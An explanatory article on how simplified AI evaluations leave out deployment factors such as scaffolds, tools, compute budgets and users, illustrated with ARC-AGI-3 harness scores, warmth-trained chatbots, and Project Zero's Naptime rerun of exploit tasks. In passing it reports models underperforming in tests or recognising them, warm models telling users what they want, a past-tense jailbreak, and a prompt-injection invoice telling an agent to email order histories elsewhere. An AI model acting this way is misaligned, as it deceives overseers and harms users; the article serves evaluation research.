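# Simplified AI Evaluations and the Deployment Factors They Leave Out

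## What a simplified evaluation leaves out

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI model or system a set of tasks under set conditions and scores what it does. Companies and governments rely partly on these scores when they make decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to produce. Many evaluations are much simpler than the use they stand in for. A simplified evaluation includes only a few of the conditions that shape behaviour in use, and the missing conditions may or may not affect the result.

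A simplified test of a household tax assistant can have little in common with the deployed product except the trained network. The test sends the model a single prompt, perhaps asking whether a home office is a deductible expense, and scores the one reply. The product that a developer builds on that model searches the web for this year's rules, runs code to work out the bill, and talks for an hour with a person who misremembers her income, argues about the deduction, and mentions halfway through that she is frightened of the debt.

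That trained network is the model. The system is the model plus everything the developer puts around it, including the software that runs it, its tools, its standing instructions, and safeguards such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A tax test that sends prompts straight to the model yields a result about the model, and anyone who applies it to the product is assuming that the rest of the system makes no difference.

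One part of the rest of the system is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that builds the model's prompts, passes on its tool calls and decides when it stops. In the tax assistant, the scaffold puts the search results into the prompt and keeps the start of the conversation available near the end. Tool access means the actions the system can take outside the conversation, such as running code, searching the web or sending email. Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" for both the tools and the code connecting them to the model. Separating the two helps in testing because an evaluator can remove web search without changing the scaffold, or rewrite the scaffold around the same search tool.

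The compute budget is how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), steps, attempts or hours a system may spend on a task. It can greatly affect the system's score. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results showing that one model, s1, scored substantially higher on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computing time for each answer. A score for s1 therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it.

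A deployment factor is a condition of real use that can change an AI system's behaviour, such as its scaffold, tools or budget. Each setting of a factor is called a level, so web search has at least two, on and off. The user is also a deployment factor, with too many levels to list.

It also matters whether the evaluator wants to measure capability, which is what a system can do when someone makes it try, or propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. Checking whether the assistant can compute the tax bill correctly tests its capability. An assistant that states the rules correctly in such a test may still have a propensity to give in when the user insists on a deduction that the law does not allow.

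Suppose the evaluator sends 100 requests for help with tax fraud and the model refuses 97. Its measured safety, meaning its score on the safety test, is 97 per cent. This differs from how safe the assistant is in use. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and the likelihood of harm depends on who is asking, how long they keep trying and what the system can do besides reply.

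### Why evaluators keep tests simple

The tax assistant often does not exist yet when evaluators test the model. Bengio and colleagues write that developers usually alternate between further training and testing until a model meets their specifications, and then combine it with an interface, filters and tools, though these stages overlap in practice. A different company may build the final product. An evaluator who wanted to include the scaffold, tools and users in an early test would have to guess at all of them.

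Limited time is another reason for simplifying. Repeating an hour-long conversation takes an hour of somebody's time, while repeating a single prompt takes seconds. Testing every combination of ten factors with two levels each requires 1,024 runs for one model, without repeats. Outside evaluators also work to short deadlines. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the nonprofit SecureBio, which assesses what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, such an evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get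 just 10 to 14 days' notice.

Some simplicity is deliberate because it makes models easier to compare. If one model took a benchmark (a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks) with web search and another took it without, nobody could tell whether the difference in their scores came from the models or from the search. Giving both the same bare prompt removes that doubt, but it tests them under a condition that may not match how either is used.

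The result of a simple test is also easier to interpret. When the assistant gets the tax bill wrong after an hour of conversation, the cause could be an out-of-date web page, a bug in the code, a wrong figure from the user or the model itself. A wrong answer to a single prompt has fewer possible causes. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system to several interacting agents brings in "a lot more sources of variance". In her view, people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Making a test more like real use may leave the evaluator less sure of what produced the score.

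### How an omission misleads

Many omissions do no harm, but those that do can mislead in three different ways. To distinguish them, let T be a model's score in the simplified test and U the score the same model would get in use, so that U − T is the effect of what the test left out. The examples below are invented.

An omission may shift every score by a similar amount. Suppose models A and B score 60 and 55 without web search, and 80 and 75 with it. A test without web search understates both models' scores by 20 points but still ranks the models correctly, and anyone who learns the size of the shift can add it to the test scores.

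Leaving out a deployment factor may change which model ranks higher. Suppose models A and B score 60 and 55 on bare prompts, but 65 and 75 with a tool for running code. The tool adds 5 points to A and 20 to B, and this 15-point difference is larger than A's 5-point lead on bare prompts, so the order flips. Adding the same constant to both bare-prompt scores cannot correct the ranking, because the tool's effect depends on the model, which experimenters call an interaction.

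A simplified evaluation can also hide a behaviour that cannot occur without the missing deployment factor. For example, an assistant with no email tool cannot send a client's tax return to the wrong address, so the test records a rate of zero for every model, including those that would often make this mistake if they could. Sending ten thousand more prompts would make the zero look more precise, but it would not show how often the mistake would happen in a product that has email.

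A factor is decisive if leaving it out would change the decision someone bases on the result, not just the score. In the example of the 20-point shift, a buyer who wants the better of the two models picks A with or without web search, so the factor is not decisive for her. It is decisive for a developer who has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70, because the test would lead the developer to release both models without them. A change in the models' ranking can also be harmless if the buyer needs only a score of 50 and either model will do. The misdirected tax return doesn't matter for a product that will never send email. Because the same factor can be decisive for one claim and irrelevant to another, an evaluator has to choose the claim before choosing the factors.

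### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evaluation gap": performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on OECD.AI, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions and among leading experts that the gap exists. The post cites Bengio and colleagues' review, so it is better evidence of agreement than of the gap itself.

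Bengio and colleagues find that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Another study they cite found that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together.

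Simplified evaluations can underestimate dangerous capabilities. Results depend heavily on the prompt and the test examples, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do something. Extra compute during use can raise a model's effective capability after testing. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have performed worse in some experimental evaluations than in other contexts, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

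Some of the gap has causes other than missing deployment factors. If developers have trained a model on a benchmark's questions, a high score partly reflects memory. Multiple-choice questions can also let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Adding web search or a talkative user to such tests would not fix these flaws. Evaluations also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

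Evaluators differ on how much can be concluded from a result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. He also thinks findings can be very meaningful, and says there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal.

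Bengio and colleagues give two examples of models that scored well but behaved poorly. In the medical example, which they say covers more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. That figure counts all the interactions, not only those that went wrong.

The other example is of models trained to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot reply to sound warmer without changing its content. They trained five models on the resulting pairs, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on trivia, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers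 7.43 percentage points more often on average. Nature published the research in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The two versions also refused the harmful requests in AdvBench at similar rates. A developer who had run only these three benchmarks would probably have concluded that making the models warmer had no drawbacks.

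Ibrahim and colleagues also tested messages that included things real users say. When the message expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for plain questions in the same analysis. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.23 points. These averages are near the bottom of the paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points, which Bengio and colleagues repeat, or below it.

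Warmth itself seems to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the cold versions did nearly as well as the originals or better. Instructing the same two models to be warm, without retraining, produced a smaller and less consistent rise in errors.

Bengio and colleagues take the example to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors through further tests, not by observing a product in use. Many of the errors appeared on plain questions that involved no sad or mistaken user. Errors rose by more than 8 points on TruthfulQA and MedQA, which are widely used question sets on falsehoods and medicine. The problem stayed hidden on the three other benchmarks partly because of the questions they contain and partly because they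 include no user who is upset or wrong. An evaluator could have added different questions and such users before release.

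## Stating the claim and listing the factors

What evaluators want to claim determines whether they should include upset users when they test a warm chatbot. If they want to claim that training for warmth did not harm the model's mathematical ability, GSM8K alone is a reasonable test, without sad users. If a company wants to claim that the chatbot gives wrong medical answers less than 5 per cent of the time, leaving out frightened patients could make the claim false. Studying the chatbot and its users more closely cannot settle the question, because they are the same in both cases.

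### Four claims and the tests they need

People use evaluations to support at least four different claims. A comparison claim is that model A is better than model B. A rate claim is that a product will misbehave at a certain rate, such as once in a thousand conversations. An inability claim is that no one in a given group, such as criminals with no scientific training, could get the model to do X. A safeguard claim is that a protection, such as a filter on harmful requests, works when people try to get past it.

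The same results can support one of these claims and be useless for another. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 per cent of conversations with calm users and 11 per cent of conversations with upset users, and a tenth of its real users are upset. Its overall rate in real use is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2 per cent. An evaluator who tests equal numbers of calm and upset users and averages the results gets 6 per cent, three times the real rate. Someone checking whether a determined person could extract the advice needs the 11 per cent figure rather than either average, because anyone can pretend to be upset. A buyer comparing this chatbot with another needs results for both with the same users.

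Let s(c) be how often the behaviour occurs under conditions c, and p(c) the share of real use under those conditions. A rate claim is about the sum of p(c)s(c) over all conditions. An inability claim is about the largest s(c) among the conditions that the group could bring about. A safeguard claim is about the largest s(c) that an attacker could bring about with the safeguard switched on. A comparison claim is about the difference in s(c) between model A and model B at the same c.

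The table applies this to the scaffold, tools, budget and user. The "worst plausible" level is the one most likely to lead to the bad result, out of those the people in question could realistically reach.

| Claim | Scaffold | Tools | Budget | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B | Hold fixed; vary if the claim is general | Hold fixed; vary if the claim is general | Hold fixed, or vary over the same sizes for both | Hold fixed: same inputs for both |
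| This product will misbehave at a certain rate | Hold fixed as shipped | Hold fixed as shipped | Sample from real use, within the product's limits | Sample from real use |
| No one in a given group could get this model to do X | Worst plausible: the best the group could build or obtain | Worst plausible: everything the group could connect | Worst plausible: the most the group could afford | Worst plausible: the group's most skilled members |
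| This safeguard holds | Hold fixed as shipped, safeguard on | Hold fixed, with the widest permissions a customer can get | Worst plausible: as many attempts as the product allows | Worst plausible: a persistent attacker who knows the safeguard |

Holding everything else fixed makes a comparison fair, but the result applies only at the settings the evaluator chose. To claim that A is better in general, an evaluator has to repeat the comparison at several settings and see whether A stays ahead.

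For a rate claim, the users matter most, because they differ from one conversation to the next while the shipped scaffold and tools stay the same. Tests that focus on the model treat differences between users as noise to remove, as Schwartz and Waters (2026) complain in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. They point out that reports of an "11% hallucination rate" seldom explain what it is 11 per cent of, for whom and under which conditions. They propose their own programme, which observes large panels of people using commercial systems, so they have a stake in this criticism. The arithmetic above still supports it, since nobody can calculate the 2 per cent without knowing how many users are upset.

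A claim that a model cannot do something is the hardest kind to support. If the model fails on a bare prompt, the evaluator has shown only that one attempt failed. How much more the evaluator must try depends on the group named in the claim, because a lone amateur and a state laboratory have very different budgets and skills.

To test a safeguard, the evaluator keeps the product as shipped and lets the attacker change anything a real attacker could. That may include the scaffold if customers can call the model from their own software. A filter that blocks every message would pass this test, so the evaluator should also run ordinary requests through the safeguard.

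### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-3 is its set of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players earn more credit for using fewer actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the formula at launch squared the ratio of human to AI actions, so a model that needed twice as many actions as the human baseline got a quarter of the credit. Under such a rule, forgetting lowers a model's score because the model has to use more actions to learn the same thing again.

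Astra played through two harnesses that preserved different information. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

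About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the effect of those two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra are consistent with its explanation. On games that Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens in total.

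The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at "max" effort and 99.9 in the adapter at "high". Effort does not explain the gap, because the adapter score at max effort was still 98.6. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, and almost none in the adapter, where they ranged from 96.7 to 99.9. The adapter scores were too close to 100 for more effort to raise them much, so they are not evidence that effort would be unimportant on harder games.

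Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, so Astra is much better than Sol when both have to rely on their own notes. These scores don't show how far ahead Astra would be if both could keep their reasoning. ARC Prize considers the minimal interface a fair test of general intelligence because it believes a future AI with human-level generality should be able to solve the games that way.

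The 99.9 per cent score supports a claim about what Astra can do with the memory features its maker provides. Anyone who had based an inability claim on 62.7 per cent as Astra's maximum score would have been wrong by 37 points on the day of publication. Neither score supports a rate claim about a product, because the games have fixed rules and no user.

Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, scores that come from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this, and gives 62.7 against 7.8 as the like-for-like comparison. ARC Prize still distinguishes the harnesses in its later testing policy, where it writes that they "answer different evaluation questions" and commits to reporting their results separately, with labels.

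### Listing factors by mechanism

Listing "harness" as a single yes-or-no factor is too coarse, because different harnesses change different things. The Provider Adapter changed what Astra could remember. A third harness that ARC Prize tried, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra built a route-finder and a program that predicted where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code.

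Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the same point in general terms. They count building the context, calling tools, reading the output, retrying, summarising and stopping as separate harness decisions, and any of them can move a score. Listing factors by how they could act on behaviour keeps such decisions apart. Five questions cover most of them:

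- What changes the information the model receives? Examples are its instructions, the files it reads and how much of the conversation it keeps.
- What changes the actions it can take, such as running code or sending email?
- What changes how long it works, in steps, tokens, attempts or hours?
- Who supplies the input, and what do they want?
- What can stop or correct it, such as a filter, a human who approves actions or an undo button?

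The evaluator first writes down the claim and the result that would overturn it. Then, under each question, she lists the conditions that differ between the planned test and real use, and writes one sentence on how each could change the behaviour in the claim. She removes any condition for which nobody can write that sentence, which usually includes the colour of the chat window.

She then sorts the remaining factors. If a factor varies in use and could plausibly overturn the claim, she tests it at several levels or in the proportions found in real use. If the product fixes a factor at one level, she keeps it at that level in the test. If a factor doesn't exist yet or is still very rare, she adds it to a watch list and notes what event would make her reconsider it. Plausibility is a judgement, and a wrong one can hide an important failure, so the list needs checking against evidence from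 similar systems.

### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop wants to launch an agent that answers customers, reads order records and attached files, and sends email. The shop claims that the agent will email one customer's details to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. This is a rate claim, and the factors might be sorted as follows.

| Factor | What it changes | Decision | Reason |
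|---|---|---|---|
| Order records with similar names | Information | Include | Opening the wrong record is a likely route to a misdirected email |
| Length of the conversation | Information and time | Include | The scaffold shortens long conversations and may lose the customer's identity |
| Confused, angry or impatient customers, and people writing for a relative | Input | Include | They vary constantly, and some ask the agent to use a new address |
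| Email tool | Actions | Hold fixed: on, with a dummy mail server | The failure cannot happen without it |
| Model, scaffold and shop's instructions | Information | Hold fixed as shipped | Every customer gets the same ones; a new version needs a new test |
| Limit on steps per request | Time | Hold fixed as shipped | The shop sets it and customers cannot raise it |
| Check of the recipient against the address on file | Correction | Hold fixed: on | It is part of the product whose rate the shop is claiming |
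| Memory of earlier conversations | Information | Watch later | It could mix up customers, but the product lacks it; retest before switching it on |
| Customers' own AI agents | Input | Watch later | Few customers use them yet; retest when the logs show regular traffic |

The evaluator should test malicious attached files on their own and report that result beside the ordinary rate, without averaging the two. Somebody could hide instructions in an invoice for the agent to send the order history to another address, an attack known as prompt injection. An accurate sample of last month's files might contain no such invoice, but once one person finds that the trick works, others can copy it.

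The table would be different for a different claim. If the shop claimed that the recipient check holds up against deliberate attempts to bypass it, ordinary confused customers would hardly matter. The evaluator would need someone who knows how the check works and tries many times to get an email past it, perhaps by first persuading the agent to change the address on file. If the shop only wanted to choose between two models for the agent, it could test both on the same few hundred cases. Those cases would not need to match the exact proportions of real use, as long as one model did better on every type of case.

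### The case for leaving factors out

The first argument against adding factors is that they make models harder to compare. A realistic scaffold can contain much of its designers' own knowledge. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize built as much human problem-solving as it could into a harness, which its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists as scoring 95.3 per cent on the public games in April 2026. The Decoder reports that every leading model had scored below 1 per cent at the benchmark's launch the month before. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's builders knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one. If models were compared using such harnesses, differences in their scores would largely reflect the engineers' work.

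Cost is just as serious a problem. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses at six effort levels each. At the prices in its table, those 12 runs cost about $358,500 in total, and adding another factor with two levels would double that. Each run exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, and no combination was run twice.

Every added factor also gives a failure one more possible cause, as in the tax assistant's hour-long conversation. Finally, nobody can test every setting, because there is no complete list of things a customer might type. An evaluator who gives up the bare prompt for realism loses a test that is easy to describe and repeat, and can still cover only some realistic settings.

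These are good reasons to use simple tests for comparison claims, and an evaluator looking for the cause of a failure should also start with one. They justify simple tests in general less well than they seem to, partly because even a simple setting involves choices that affect the results. The Standard harness treated all models alike by discarding something that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on. Zhang and colleagues note that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others.

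ARC Prize has moved some way towards this view. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. This rule addresses most of the worry about comparing engineers and still allows the features that real products use.

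Realistic evaluations can also cost less than simplified ones. Astra's adapter runs cost between $17,332 and $23,457, while the Standard runs cost between $26,098 and $49,791, because a model that retains its earlier reasoning generates less new reasoning.

Testing every setting is impossible, but none of the four claims requires it. A rate claim needs a fair sample. If the furniture shop draws 3,000 conversations at random from realistic use and finds no misdirected email, it can say with about 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would produce no misdirected email in 3,000 conversations only about 5 per cent of the time. The sample includes angry customers, long chats and similar names about as often as they occur in realistic use, so the shop does not have to test each combination separately. Inability and safeguard claims depend on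 the worst settings, so evaluators can skip ordinary ones, although the worst ones are difficult to find.

An evaluator who cannot include a decisive factor in a test can still report the result honestly by narrowing the claim, for example to "The agent misdirected no email in 3,000 short conversations with polite customers." A press release that shortens this to "The agent misdirected no email" is misleading because it omits the test conditions.

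### Publishing the harness with the score

Zhang and colleagues want to make such narrowing compulsory for agents. They propose that nobody should treat scores on long agent tasks as valid for comparing models unless the harness is public. They accept two designs for a comparison. The first runs every model in a single specified harness, which gives a clean ranking that holds for that harness. The second runs several models in several harnesses and reports how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from the harnesses, along with how often two models swap places.

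The paper cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, to show why this matters. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own. A reader who compared its 55.4 per cent in Claude Code with a rival's score in the standard scaffold could easily credit the model with the scaffold's contribution. The example compares one model's gain with the spread across six models, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how common it is.

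Zhang and colleagues limit their proposal to long tasks with many steps and tool calls, and to models of similar ability. They do not claim that the harness matters more than the model for short questions, or when one model is far stronger than the rest. A rate claim also needs more than disclosure of the harness, because the harness does not include the shop's customers.

Full disclosure may sometimes be impossible. For example, ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra, so it can report that the feature was on but not what the reasoning contained.

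Disclosing a harness also does little good if readers see the score without the disclosure. ARC Prize clearly named both harnesses in its announcement, but journalists still compared scores from different ones. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed the same mismatched pair, 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 and 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6, in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain that results may come from either harness. The *Results* column also lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. With gaps that small, a buyer would need to know which harness produced each score before preferring one model.

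## How scaffolds, tools and compute change measured capability

A buyer who knows which harness produced a score still can't tell how much the score would change in another. Measured differences for the same model range from less than one point to well over 50. One of the largest comes from a 2024 test of computer security skills. Some models scored almost nothing with a bare prompt but solved nearly every task of one type when given tools and several attempts.

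### A capability the first test missed

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) includes tasks in which a language model must find and trigger a security flaw in a small program. A full solution scores 1 and a partial one scores less. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on the "buffer overflow" tasks, where the flaw lets a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Meta's researchers concluded that language models still needed to improve on these tasks and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state.

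Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model received the program's source code in one prompt and had to reply with only the input that would break it. It could not write out its reasoning, try an input or correct a near miss, and human security researchers rely on all three. They therefore built Naptime, a scaffold that let the model reason at length, look through the code, run its own scripts and watch how the program behaved, and that checked answers automatically. They ran the original prompt and Naptime on the same buffer overflow tasks, scoring either a single attempt or the best of 20.

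| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Glazunov and Brand's headline 20-fold improvement compares Meta's score of 0.05 from one attempt with Naptime's 1.00 from ten or more. It combines the effects of tools and extra attempts, which the table shows separately. Twenty attempts without tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, while a single attempt in Naptime raised it to 0.71. Glazunov and Brand expected the score without tools to level off at around 0.5 with further attempts, because all the successes were partial and depended on hitting the right input length.

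GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Smaller models had difficulty chaining several tool calls reliably, and an evaluator who tested Naptime only on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have concluded that tools were unimportant. Gemini 1.5 Flash was held back by its prompt, which did not mention that the model needed to exploit a security flaw. Adding one sentence to say so raised its score at 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

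The improvement on a second set of tasks, "advanced memory corruption", was smaller. Glazunov and Brand report a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the previous top score, and GPT-4 Turbo's own published score was 0.16. Some programs also had an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in Naptime with 20 attempts.

Part of that improvement came from better measurement. Glazunov and Brand had added software that detects crashes more consistently, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the corrected tasks from 0.12 to 0.26 with the original prompt and one attempt. Naptime raised it slightly further, to 0.32. The benefit of Naptime was clearer at 20 attempts, where the model scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with the original prompt and the same crash detector.

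The rerun shows that results from the bare prompt were not enough to conclude that the models couldn't do these tasks, but it does not refute Meta's prediction about real attacks. Glazunov and Brand thought the models still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work, because the test programs always contained a flaw, while a real researcher first has to work out where to look. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* reports that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, later found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite in time for its developers to fix it before release. Big Sleep was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on the original buffer overflow prompt. These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do in cybersecurity.

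### Large gaps between scaffolds

A model can score very differently in two scaffolds, even when both provide tools. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) typically runs models in both a scaffold made for the benchmark and a general-purpose one. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34 per cent in HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent, and o4-mini's two scores differed by nearly 48 points. Sonnet outscored GPT-5 in both scaffolds, but GPT-5 would appear better if its SWE-Agent score were compared with Sonnet's score in the generalist scaffold.

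Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models on a range of benchmarks. They predicted each score from the benchmark and the amount of money spent, and found that adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a given performance about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving equals roughly two years of that progress.

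On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. The models' ranking changed substantially between scaffolds on most benchmarks, though it stayed largely the same on SciCode.

These comparisons are better evidence about HAL's particular scaffolds than about scaffolds in general. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results depend on using the generalist scaffold as the baseline, and that the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls. Some of the specialist scaffolds may also work well only on their own benchmark. Most appear on just one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good scaffold or easy tasks.

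*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled experiment by an independent researcher, avoids some of these problems. It recorded four predictions in advance and then tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts planned for each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. The third makes the model write a complete plan before it receives any tools.

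Starace predicted that changing the scaffold would move at least one model's score by 10 points or more on the easier questions. That prediction held, with a gap of 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The other three did less well:

- More capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between best and worst scaffold did shrink from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder ones it was 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable of the three had the largest gap.
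- The planner, actor and rater would beat ReAct on hard questions but not on easy ones. They clearly beat it on hard questions for the three Claude models, but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- Planning first would help most with questions that came with documents. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and its result disappeared when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. With just 16 such questions, the experiment was a weak test of the idea.

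The 28-point gap for Opus also depends on how Starace treated that fault, which mostly stopped runs in the two planning scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if the affected runs are excluded and 14 if they are counted as wrong answers. The larger figure may be too high if the fault occurred more often on harder questions, because excluding those runs would inflate the planning scaffolds' scores.

Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. A separate planning step may help most when a model cannot otherwise reason before acting, so the gaps could differ with reasoning on.

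### When a rerun moves the score as much as a scaffold

Small experiments can produce large gaps by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same 15 retail tasks in each of the four scaffolds supplied with tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in the tool-calling scaffold and 0.400 in the ReAct one, a difference of 27 points, or only four tasks.

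They then repeated one of the 12 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool calling, without changing anything. Its score rose 13 points, from 0.733 to 0.867, because it completed two tasks it had failed the first time. Several differences between scaffolds were no larger than this. For instance, Sonnet's scores with the tool-calling and "act" scaffolds differed by 7 points. The difference between the best and worst scaffolds was not statistically significant for any of the three models.

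The choice of scaffold may still have a real effect, since ReAct produced the lowest score for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the models' results were independent, the chance of the same scaffold coming last for all three would be about one in 16. Fifteen tasks are too few to show how large the effect is. Repeating a single combination takes no more work than trying one more scaffold, and without that repeat, a reader might have attributed a 13-point difference to the scaffold.

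### Scaffolds that barely moved the score

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested whether the programming scaffolds that companies put a lot of work into beat a simple loop. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with its own Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several possible actions and rate them before the system takes one.

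METR resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Codex may have been slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison was demanding for the company scaffolds because METR compared each with whichever of its own two scaffolds had seemed better for that model in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. The agents also had no user to talk to during the tasks, whereas people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user.

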